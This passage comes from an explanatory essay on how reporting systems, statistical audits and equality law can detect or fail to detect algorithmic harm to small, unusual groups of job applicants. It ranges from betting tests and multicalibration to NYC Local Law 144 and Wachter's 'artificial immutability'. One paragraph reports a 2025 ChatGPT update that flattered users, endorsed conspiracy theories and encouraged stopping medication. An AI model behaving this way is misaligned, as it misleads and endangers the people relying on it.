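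Suppose that, in the hiring example, everyone the tool wrongly rejected is equally likely to report and nobody else reports. Suppose also that each report includes all twelve features, and that the administrator knows how common each of the 4,096 combinations is. She applies the betting test with a factor of 2 and a 10% error level.

Her imaginary money for a combination must reach 4,096 ÷ 0.1 = $40,960. The 50 people are 0.05% of applicants, so *βp* is 0.001. With the largest permitted bet, *λ* = 1, a report from their combination multiplies her money by 1.999 and any other report multiplies it by 0.999. They send about 0.4% of reports, so the natural logarithm of her money grows on average by this much per report:

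0.004 × ln 1.999 + 0.996 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.00177

The natural logarithm of 40,960 is about 10.62, and 10.62 ÷ 0.00177 is about 6,000, so she would need reports from roughly 60% of the 10,035 people the tool wrongly rejected. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the procedure starts with a bet of zero and raises it only after reports from the combination appear.

The other methods do no better. The cautious Z-test would need more than 900,000 reports. The faster version would need about 3,600 in theory, but without a minimum it could raise an alarm if two of the first 100 reports shared a combination. Even if all 4,096 combinations were equally common, such a match would occur by chance about 70% of the time.

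Changing the example shows why the betting test needs so many reports.

| Situation | Reports needed | Reports from the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people share the combination, and she tests all 4,096 | 6,000 | 24 |
| 50 people share it, and she tests only this one | 1,300 | 5 |
| 500 people share it, and she tests all 4,096 | 630 | 24 |

When she tests every combination, she needs about 24 reports from the affected combination, whether 50 or 500 people share it. If the tool wrongly rejects 80% of those people, 24 reports is 6% of the 400 victims in the group of 500, but 60% of the 40 victims in the group of 50. Dai and colleagues prove a related result, that if two groups are over-represented by the same factor, their tests will tend to find the larger one first. Their mortgage experiment dropped groups below 0.1% of applicants, so it would have excluded a group as small as the one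 with 50 people.

Dai and colleagues found that correcting for many groups delayed the alarm only slightly in the vaccine data, but in the hiring example the correction more than quadruples the number of reports needed. Someone who already suspected this combination could therefore test it alone and need thousands fewer reports. The suspicion would have to come from a source other than those reports, because testing a combination on the same reports that made it stand out would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve.

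A larger pool of applicants would also help. If wrongly rejected applicants reported at the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, collecting 6,000 reports would take about 520,000 applicants. Few employers have that many, but a vendor might. The pymetrics records covered nearly 3.4 million applicants, but pooling them would help only if the same fault affected the models for many positions.

### The case for collecting reports

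*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for this kind of reporting, first made in June 2025. Under the proposal, people report specific experiences with a particular system, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain findings lead to action. The paper argues that users notice problems developers did not think to test for, and that organizations find statistics harder to dismiss than individual stories.

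Their opening example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it excessively agreeable. Users posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Social media worked as an informal reporting system because the fault affected so many people and was easy to illustrate. A fault that affects a small share of users and doesn't make a popular post could go unnoticed.

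Complaints reveal a pattern only if someone analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in its database, even though academics have found worrying trends there. Staff at the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, in contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often. Most AI incident databases can't support either approach, because they collect news stories about many different systems.

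### Objections to relying on reports

Unequal reporting can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. If the 40 applicants were only a quarter as likely as average to report harm, their eightfold over-representation would fall to about twofold, and a test with a factor of 2 would probably never identify them. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

False reports are a more obvious worry. The 2025 method can allow for them if the administrator is willing to assume how often people make them. If a group is over-represented by at least *β*, then:

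share of the group harmed ≥ (*β* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

Here *h* is the rate at which harmed members report and *f* is the rate at which unharmed members do, each divided by the population's average reporting rate. Suppose *β* is 1.5, harmed members report at twice the average rate, and unharmed members report at the average rate. Then at least (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), or half, of the group must have suffered harm. As with *b*, the administrator can't calculate *h* or *f* from the reports.

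The formula offers little protection against deliberately false reports. In the hiring example, fewer than 20 false reports in a row from one combination could trigger the alarm. An administrator could ask for proof that each person had applied, but this would make reporting harder for everyone. Abuse is a practical concern for the CFPB, which received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. In June 2026, it announced changes to its complaint portal, which it said credit repair firms and social media influencers had abused (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

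People who don't know that a system harmed them will not complain. An employer could reduce this problem by linking to the reporting form in every rejection email and inviting applicants to use it even if they don't suspect a mistake. But the reports would then include many correct rejections, which would make a pattern of errors harder to find.

Outsiders may also be unable to work out how common each group is. In the vaccine test, the researchers had separate figures for age and sex, so they multiplied the two shares to estimate the size of each combined group. With twelve features, this method can be badly wrong because traits tend to occur together. If half of 100,000 applicants had each feature, multiplying would predict about 24 people per combination. If 50 people actually shared a combination, they would appear to send twice their expected share of reports even if the tool treated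 them no worse than anyone else. Applicants also may not know which features a vendor records, especially if the vendor derives them from how applicants play a game.

The employer or vendor could supply the missing figures, and either could run the reporting system. Either could also change the tool or how it uses the tool, but might ignore the findings or keep them private. An independent organization has more reason to publish, but it may lack both the data and a steady income. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension that collected evidence about drivers' pay. A more successful pay-tracking project, FairFare, pooled data that helped drivers organize and directly affected legislation.

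### Where people can report in late 2026

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI. Existing channels mostly handle complaints one at a time.

In the United States, the CFPB's complaint database covers loans and credit reports but not hiring, and outsiders can now learn less from it. In August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints, arguing that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It also dropped its data visualizations, and consumer advocates warned that patterns of misconduct would be harder to see (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). ProPublica had used the accounts in several investigations (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another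 Business-Friendly Move*). The accounts help identify unusual groups because people can mention circumstances that no box on the form covers.

The EU AI Act created a more general channel. Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its monitoring, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a new decision or compensation.

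The EU's AI Office has its own complaint form for AI systems that it supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists LinkedIn among those platforms, so a job seeker could probably use the form to complain about an AI system built into LinkedIn. To complain about a separate vendor's hiring tool, she would normally have to go to a national authority. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, complainants must identify themselves, which may discourage people who fear losing future work. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that public interest organizations can also use the form, so a union or charity could complain under its own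 name.

National complaint channels are uneven. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list named contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March. Germany has since made its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the central point for complaints under the Act. It will forward complaints to other authorities where necessary, including the financial regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Denmark had still not named its authorities when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August, because the bill to do so had lapsed with the March election. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

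A rejected applicant may also struggle to name a rule that the employer or vendor has broken, because the main duties for hiring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, from that date, certain organizations that use high-risk systems must assess the systems' effects on people's rights and send the results to the authority.

A national authority could be well placed to run the test that Dai and colleagues designed. It receives complaints from the public, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says it can also obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. It would still need to know how common each combination of features was among all applicants, and perhaps only the employer has those records. Its complaint form would also have to ask every applicant for the same features,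 and its staff would have to count complaints by combination, though Article 85 doesn't require either step.

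## Auditing a system when the harmed group is unknown

The 50 people whom the hiring tool mostly fails are hard to find through complaints. An administrator who tested every combination of features would need about 6,000 reports to detect their combination. An audit, a systematic test of how a system behaves across many cases, can instead start from the employer's records. Those records include people who never complained and show how many people with each combination the tool accepted.

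### What decision records can show

Suppose an auditor has the features and result of all 100,000 applicants and knows, as the example assumes, that all of them were qualified. She counts the wrongful rejections for each of the 4,096 combinations of features. At an error rate of 10%, she would expect 5 among the 50 people, but she finds 40. The chance of 40 or more at that rate is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so the result stands out however many combinations she tests. If she accepts a 5% risk of any false alarm and divides it equally among the 4,096 tests, even 17 wrongful rejections among the 50 would be statistically significant.

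This method fails for much smaller groups. If three people share a combination, the probability that the tool wrongly rejects all three by chance is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If every combination described three people, about four of the 4,096 would show this pattern by chance. Those four would have the same counts as a combination that the tool really does mishandle. The smallest group that would pass her test is five people, all wrongly rejected.

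The higher a system's rejection rate, the larger a group must be before an audit can show that it is at a disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi et al., 2025) calls this minimum size the "resolution limit" of an audit. It calculates that when a system rejects 90% of everyone, a single test requires a group of at least 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. An auditor testing 4,096 groups would need a group of more than 100 at that rejection rate, and 13 at 41.8%, the average rejection rate in the pymetrics data.

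*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, builds on this work with a score that counts only the part of a gap that luck can't explain. The tool wrongly rejects the 50 people 70 percentage points more often than others, and the plausible range for the true gap is about 59 to 81 points, so their score would be 59. The three people would score zero once the auditor widened the range to allow for 4,096 tests. A zero means that the auditor can't tell from the records whether the tool treats them unfairly. The paper's proposed summary measure averages the scores over all groups, so a score of 59 for one of the 4,096 combinations would add only about 0.014 points to the average. An auditor looking for a small group therefore has to read the individual scores.

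*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, measured its largest gaps between groups defined by two traits at once, such as race and type of insurance. The smallest of these groups had only 30 to 45 patients. Because the audit had not set a minimum group size in advance, it did not test these gaps for significance or claim them as findings.

Someone has to bear the burden of this uncertainty. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an "optimist's" test, which presumes that a system is fair until the data prove that it falls below some standard for a group, and a "pessimist's" test, which presumes that it is unfair until the data prove that it meets the standard. Suppose the standard is accepting 70% of qualified applicants. A system could never pass the pessimist's test for a group of three, even by accepting all three,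 because a system that accepted exactly 70% would do the same about a third of the time. The optimist's test would leave most very small groups without protection, while the pessimist's would fail almost any system that assesses people with rare combinations of characteristics.

An auditor who can run the tool can invent hundreds of applicants with the rare combination and see how often it rejects them, provided she can give them realistic values for everything else the tool uses. Her estimate of how the tool behaves would then depend much less on chance. But invented applicants never do the job, so she still could not show that the rejections were mistakes.

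### Searching overlapping subgroups

A fault may also affect a broader group than the people with one exact combination of features. For example, the tool might mishandle everyone who has a licence and has spent more than a year out of work, whatever their other ten features. If each feature can be yes, no or ignored, twelve features define 531,441 overlapping groups, which a computer can still check one by one. Forty features would define more than 10¹⁹ groups, too many to check this way.

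*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a model that accepts all Black men and white women and rejects all Black women and white men. The model accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so a check on either trait alone shows no disparity. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fairer often leave violations of this kind.

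An auditor can find such groups without listing them all by training a second model to predict the system's decisions from people's traits. If the second model predicts better than the overall acceptance rate alone would allow, the people it singles out are a group that the system treats differently. The auditor needs the traits and the decisions, plus the true outcomes to compare error rates. Kearns and colleagues had protected characteristics in mind, but an auditor could use any recorded features.

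Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem: finding a rule that beats guessing when no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve that problem quickly in every case, even for simple groups defined by a few yes/no traits. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work well. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups defined by 18 attributes in a public dataset on communities and crime. However, a badly treated group may still exist even if such a search finds nothing.

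Their definition of fairness creates a separate difficulty for small groups, because it weights each gap by the group's size:

share of people in the group × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ *γ*

Here *γ* is the tolerance the auditor chooses. For the 50 people, the left side is 0.0005 × 0.70, or 0.00035. A gap of 0.07 percentage points affecting half of all applicants would count the same. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a tolerance of 0.01 gives essentially no protection to any group below 1% of the population. They add that the rule discourages developers from collecting more data on a minority, because the same gap counts for more when the group makes up a larger share of the data.

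Kearns and colleagues included the weight because estimates for small groups are unreliable. This unreliability is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but the weight would hide the 50 people even though the evidence about them is overwhelming. A significance test accounts for unreliable estimates without discarding a small group whose treatment is extreme.

### Multicalibration

A related method corrects a model's scores instead of only testing its decisions. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% do repay. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 borrowers with that score repay. If 100 of the 1,000 are self-employed newcomers to the country, and 95 of those newcomers repay, the score is right on average but far too low for them. A lender that raised its threshold to 80% would refuse all 100 newcomers.

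Multicalibration requires the scores to be approximately right within every group in a large collection, including overlapping ones. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, along with an algorithm for achieving it. The algorithm looks for a group and a score level at which predictions and outcomes differ by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. The groups don't have to be related to sensitive traits, but they must be large enough.

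When a group does better than a model's scores predicted, the model may have overlooked these people's potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this ambiguity by counting errors against a model only when they affect groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data. Kearns and colleagues explain that such a restriction is needed because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of everyone it got wrong. An auditor who defines a group by the model's errors therefore shows only that the model is imperfect.

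*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more practical version of the method that needs only a list of features and finds the badly predicted regions itself. Meta has used it on hundreds of models, and in live comparisons it beat an older correction method on 24 of 27. To avoid fitting chance patterns, it stops when further corrections no longer improve predictions on held-out data, and it does not split off regions that contain too little information. These safeguards are sensible, but they may leave errors for rare combinations of features uncorrected. Meta's results are evidence that predictions improved overall, but they don't show whether people in very small groups benefited.

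*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the usual fairness guarantees cover only groups that someone named in advance or that the algorithm happened to flag, and that the researchers behind a leading method tested it on about 14 to 28 combinations of traits. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a standard measure of the remaining error can look small for a small group even when the predictions for that group are badly wrong, so it also reports the worst group's error after adjusting for the group's size.

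### Comparing similar people

An auditor can begin with one applicant and examine how the system treated the people most like her. Researchers adapted this method, called situation testing, from a legal technique in 2011. It requires the decision records, a protected trait and a way to measure how similar two people are. If a bank refused a woman a loan, for example, the auditor finds the women and the men whose finances were most similar to hers. If the bank refused many more of those women than men, it may have discriminated against her.

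Alvarez and Ruggieri (*Counterfactual Situation Testing*, 2025) object that this comparison treats salary and savings as if sex had no influence on them. In their example, a woman earns 35,000 and has 7,048 in her account. Their method uses a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects finances, to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. It then compares women whose finances resemble hers with men whose finances resemble that estimate. In experiments on synthetic and real data, it detected more potential discrimination than the older test. The results depend on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no single model is correct.

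Both versions require a trait to compare, which the applicant with the rare combination lacks. The auditor could instead compare her with qualified people who differ from her in just one of the twelve features. If the tool rejects about 10% of the people in each of these twelve neighboring combinations but 80% of those in hers, the difference would stand out. The comparison still depends on how many people share her combination, so the same minimum size applies.

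An auditor can rerun one applicant's data through the tool with a single input changed, which avoids having to find similar applicants for comparison. If the decision changes, the test shows that the input affected it, but not that the original decision was wrong. Counterfactual explanations, discussed earlier, have the same limit. The altered data may also describe a person who could not exist. For example, changing a man's age from 45 to 20 but leaving his 22 years of work experience would reveal little about how the tool treats young applicants.

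### Clustering: the Dutch student grants

Auditors can use clustering to look for unfairly treated groups without starting from a protected trait or a complainant. A program groups people with similar features into clusters and looks for clusters with unusually many errors or bad results. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit has tested such a tool on a real scandal.

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple formula to decide which students to check for grant fraud. Students who lived away from their parents got a larger grant, and some gave a false address to get it. The formula assigned higher risk to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to fit the profile. In 2024 the government apologized for indirect discrimination and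 announced €61 million in compensation.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether clustering could have revealed the problem without data on migration background. The clustering tool needs each person's features and a number to compare, which here records whether the formula rated the student high-risk. It starts with everyone in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster in which that number varies most and splits it into two sets of similar people. It keeps the split if either part's average is at least as high as the original cluster's and both parts are above a minimum size.

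A tool that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, correcting for the number of clusters. In simulations, these two precautions prevented false findings. On data from 214,599 students from 2014, the tool produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
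|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from national statistics that the tool never used. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students from the group that had suffered discrimination.

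This was a fairly easy test because the formula used only three traits, with 160 possible combinations. An auditor could have listed the rating for each, and the clusters largely reproduce the formula's own rules. Without the national statistics, the auditor would have learned that vocational students living near home received more scrutiny, but not that the extra scrutiny fell heavily on one ethnic minority. As Holstege and colleagues say, the tool can't establish discrimination on its own, and human experts must judge what it finds.

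It would also miss the 50 job applicants. The researchers considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 for the 2014 data, and from 1,000 to 5,000 for a smaller 2019 dataset. A lower minimum would allow smaller clusters, but they would again be hard to tell from chance.

### When nobody learns who would have succeeded

Holstege and colleagues compared how often the formula rated students high-risk, not how often it was wrong. DUO knew the truth only for the students its staff had checked, who were 3,179 of the 298,882 in the two years studied. A fraud check at least gives an answer about the person checked, whereas rejecting someone for a job or loan does not show whether the rejection was correct.

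The hiring example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone was qualified. A real auditor would see only that the tool had rejected 40 of 50 people with one combination, and perhaps none of the 40 could do the job. Many combinations will have high rejection rates for good reasons, such as applicants lacking a licence that the work requires. Multicalibration doesn't solve the problem, since it relies on outcome data that exist mostly for people the system accepted.

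If the ten people with the combination whom the tool accepted do much better at work than other new employees, the tool may be applying a higher standard to people like them. But ten is a small number, and they may be the strongest of the 50.

The employer could also reassess rejected applicants, but a random sample would include few of the 40. A better plan is to use the decision records to find combinations with surprisingly high rejection rates, then have qualified staff assess the people in them. Interviewing all 40 would show whether the tool was wrong about them. The employer would have to agree, since the auditor doesn't have the applicants' names.

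### What outsiders can do without the company's help

Researchers who have no access to a company's records can send it invented applications that differ in chosen characteristics. This works well for testing a suspected fault. Searching for an unknown one would take at least five applications for each of 4,096 combinations of characteristics. That is 20,480 applications to a single employer, and the employer would probably notice. Some tools are also hard to test this way. Bommasani and colleagues note that invented applicants can't easily play pymetrics's games.

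The researchers also explain why other kinds of study miss repeated rejection. A study of one employer can't follow an applicant to the next, invented applications don't reveal what part an algorithm played, and inspecting the model alone doesn't show what happened to real applicants. Their own access depended on pymetrics's consent, came with confidentiality terms and lasted only until the end of 2025. They had to ask pymetrics to run its models to find out how applicants would have fared in other jobs. They recommend that policymakers create new ways for independent researchers to study hiring algorithms.

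Users can also run audits if they pool their records. Algorithm Audit offers its clustering tool free on a website that requires no programming, so a union could use it. The union would need records from people the system accepted as well as those it rejected to calculate a rejection rate. Its members' records are also unlikely to include many people with any one rare combination of characteristics.

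To find a group like the 50, an auditor would ideally have every applicant's features and result, permission to run the tool, and some way to assess rejected applicants. Only the employer and vendor can provide all of these, and they have little reason to unless a law requires it.

### What audit laws require in late 2026

The best-known audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, and penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

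The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The hiring tool's ratio for women is almost perfect, so the employer could publish an excellent result while the tool kept rejecting most qualified people with the rare combination.

Even for race and sex, the required figures can mislead. When a tool gives scores instead of yes/no results, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues show in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the score range. For instance, if an employer interviews only the top 10%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one gets nearly all the interviews. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between a vendor's overall totals and the results for each job, although the pymetrics totals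 hid disparities by race.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could search for unknown groups, but nothing requires it, and the company paying for the audit might not welcome it.

Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 appears to be poor. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so the absence of an audit doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The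 Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). In a statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

The city has promised to improve enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That would produce more audits by race and sex, but it would not help the 50 people unless the city also changed what auditors must test.

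The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have annual independent audits of their compliance with the Act, but most employers and hiring vendors fall outside it. The EU AI Act's main duties for hiring tools, which start in December 2027, are mostly self-regulatory, according to Holstege and colleagues. Data protection law also restricts the collection of information on ethnicity, religion and health, which makes even ordinary group comparisons difficult. The AI Act allows companies to use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, but it is unclear how that exception fits with the GDPR. A search across ordinary features such as work history would not need the exception, though neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act specifically requires such a search.

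## Group privacy, and equality law for groups made by algorithms

Suppose an auditor finds the 50 applicants and proves that the hiring tool wrongly rejects most of them. The applicants would probably still lose a discrimination case, because equality law covers unequal treatment only on particular grounds, and an unusual work history is not one of them. Some scholars want to extend equality law to people like these, and others want to give groups a right to privacy. Several ordinary legal claims don't require the claimant to belong to a group.

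### Why equality law uses lists

Every way of choosing among applicants treats them unequally, so legislators single out the grounds that are hardest to justify. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* gives four common reasons to treat a ground as suspect. People may be unable to change the characteristic, decisions based on it often reflect prejudice, the people who share it may be a vulnerable minority, and society may have excluded them in the past.

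A closed list names every protected ground, while an open one lets courts recognize others. The United States, Canada and Europe each use both kinds.

| | Rules that mainly bind governments | Rules that bind private employers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which has no list | Federal statutes with closed lists, including race, sex, religion, disability and age from 40 |
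| Canada | The Charter of Rights and Freedoms, whose list courts can extend | Federal and provincial human rights statutes, mostly with closed lists |
| Europe | The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter, whose lists give examples | EU directives with closed lists, including ethnic origin, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation |

The open rules therefore do little for someone rejected by a private company, and they are weaker than they look even against a government. Under the US Constitution, anyone can challenge an official classification, but the government usually needs only a rational reason for it unless the ground is suspect.

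The US Supreme Court allows a "class of one" claim by a person who belongs to no group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for 15 feet. The claimant must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. Someone harmed by a model accidentally would struggle to prove intent. In 2008 the Court barred government employees from using this argument against their employer.

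Canadian courts can add grounds of discrimination analogous to those listed in the Charter, and have added sexual orientation, marital status and citizenship. Since a 1999 Supreme Court decision, *Corbiere*, they have asked whether a characteristic is one a person cannot change, or can change only with unacceptable harm to her identity. A mixture of licences and past jobs would probably fail that test. Quebec's human rights statute goes further than most by covering "social condition", which includes poverty.

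The European Convention forbids discrimination on listed grounds "or other status", but the European Court of Human Rights reads those words in light of the listed examples and does not apply them to every difference between people. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter shows in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the EU equality directives even more strictly. It held in 2014 that obesity is not itself a protected ground, although it can be protected when it amounts to a disability.

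The court's 2016 decision in *Parris* is especially unhelpful to people with rare combinations of traits. A Dublin college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or formed a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris could not have met that condition with his male partner, because Irish law did not recognize civil partnerships until he was 64. The court found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognize a new category that combined them. Since the court would not combine two grounds that the law lists, a claim based on a combination of twelve unlisted features would have little chance of succeeding.

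Closed lists do have advantages. An employer can tell in advance what the law forbids, and a person whose characteristic is on the list doesn't have to persuade a judge to protect it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* adds that elected legislators usually write the list, and that naming a ground publicly condemns its use. Courts applying an open rule can respond to new forms of unfairness sooner, but only when someone brings a case.

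### Wachter's three routes

Wachter divides unprotected algorithmic groups into two kinds. People can name and understand some of them, such as dog owners, video gamers or single parents. Others are "incomprehensible" because a system defines them by signals that mean nothing to a person, such as pixels or mouse movements, or by a rule that no one could put into words. The 50 applicants fall between the two. Anyone can read their twelve answers, but nobody has a name for people who give those answers or a reason to think of them as a group.

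If an algorithmic group overlaps heavily with a protected one, its members may have a claim for indirect discrimination. Wachter focuses on the groups that don't overlap and examines three ways to bring them within equality law.

Groups made by algorithms are hard to bring under equality law by arguing that they resemble the groups it already protects. Dog owners, for example, can give up their dogs, owning one is not a fundamental choice like a religion, and they have no history of oppression. Many algorithmic groups also change whenever the model does, so a disadvantage may not follow the same people from work to housing to education. Society has no concept of a group such as "people who scroll like this". Objecting that the trait is irrelevant doesn't help either, because machine learning is designed to find correlations and can make almost any trait look relevant.

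Another approach starts from what makes discrimination wrong. Philosophers have proposed that it demeans people, stigmatizes them or fails to respect their autonomy. Wachter finds that in all these accounts the discriminator treats some people as worth less than others. But a bank can lower dog owners' credit scores without thinking they are worth less than other people.

The remaining route is to appeal to the law's purpose of closing gaps between groups. This requires a comparison with people who are better off, and for many algorithmic groups it is hard to say who those people are. For the combination of 50, for example, the comparison would be with all other applicants.

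Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. As Wachter notes, US law bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, although people with a genetic predisposition to a disease were not a traditionally stigmatized group. Legislators can evidently protect a group that has no history of oppression. But they could describe that group in a sentence, and an algorithm may produce thousands of groups that can't be described so simply.

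### Artificial immutability

Since none of the routes works, Wachter starts with the harm instead. Most scholars agree that equality law should at least secure people's access to jobs, education, loans and housing so that they can pursue their own goals. To plan, people need criteria that are stable, open, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least by common sense. Someone who wants to go to university can work for better grades, but she can't prepare for a test of how her eyes move.

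Wachter calls a trait "artificially immutable" when the way a system works, rather than birth, prevents people from controlling it in practice. She identifies five sources of this immutability.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Nobody tells an applicant which criteria the system uses |
| Vagueness | A lender says that "online behavior" counts, but not which behavior is good |
| Instability | The criteria change as the model learns from new data |
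| Involuntariness and invisibility | Interview software measures eye movements or heartbeat |
| Lack of a social concept | The system relies on a clicking pattern that has no name |

In equality law, courts and legislators are already wary of judging people by what they can't change, and she argues that they should be similarly wary of judging people by these traits. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because knowing that software tracks your eye movements doesn't let you control them.

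Using a suspect trait can still be justified. Laws against child labor, for example, discriminate by age, and few people object. Wachter leaves open which uses of artificially immutable traits are justified, but connects the question to a "right to reasonable inferences" that she and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt proposed earlier. Before using an inference in an important decision, an organization would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

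The hiring tool accepts about 90% of qualified applicants, so it could pass a regulator's test of overall reliability. The right would therefore help the 50 applicants only if the employer also had to check whether the tool was reliable for unusual people.

### The problem of limits

Every predictive model sorts people into groups in ways that few of them can see or control. If belonging to such a group were enough for protection, nearly every automated decision would be suspect. Some traits that people can't control are also good grounds for a decision. Wachter cites the legal scholar Patrick Shin's example of singing ability, which is partly a matter of luck, though an opera company has good reason to consider it.

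Wachter can reply that artificial immutability only creates a need for a justification, and the opera company has one. But then the outcome would depend almost entirely on the justification. A judge would have to decide whether each criterion was good enough, and employers would lose the certainty that a list provides. A general ban on unfair sorting has the same difficulty, because people disagree about what is unfair even when they agree on the facts.

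A narrower rule could reduce this problem. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* favors rules for particular sectors over a general rule for all algorithms, because a criterion that is acceptable in advertising may be unacceptable in insurance. US credit regulations already allow a lender's scoring system to use an applicant's age only if the system is statistically sound, and the system may not count being 62 or older against an applicant. Legislators could require similar evidence for other features used in hiring or lending without deciding whether the people affected form a group.

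Another objection is that private companies have no general duty to be rational, and Creel and Hellman accept this for isolated decisions. Their argument about scale partly answers the objection, but it does little to help someone rejected by only one employer.

Control is also an imperfect measure of what went wrong for the 50. If the employer announced that it preferred people with two previous jobs, the criterion would be open and stable, and some applicants could eventually meet it. The tool would still mistakenly reject qualified people who don't meet it today. Wachter's theory is better at explaining why people can't plan around a secret criterion than at showing that a particular decision was mistaken.

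Two short responses to Wachter's work suggest putting less weight on groups. Brand (2022), in *AI and anti-discrimination law*, observes that an applicant's choice of internet browser might accurately explain why a bank refused her a loan without being a valid reason to refuse it. Mélanie Gornet, writing alongside Brand, points out that a system can treat groups equally by treating everyone badly, whereas an individual right guarantees each person some minimum. On either view, a person could demand a good reason without proving she belonged to any group.

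### Privacy for groups

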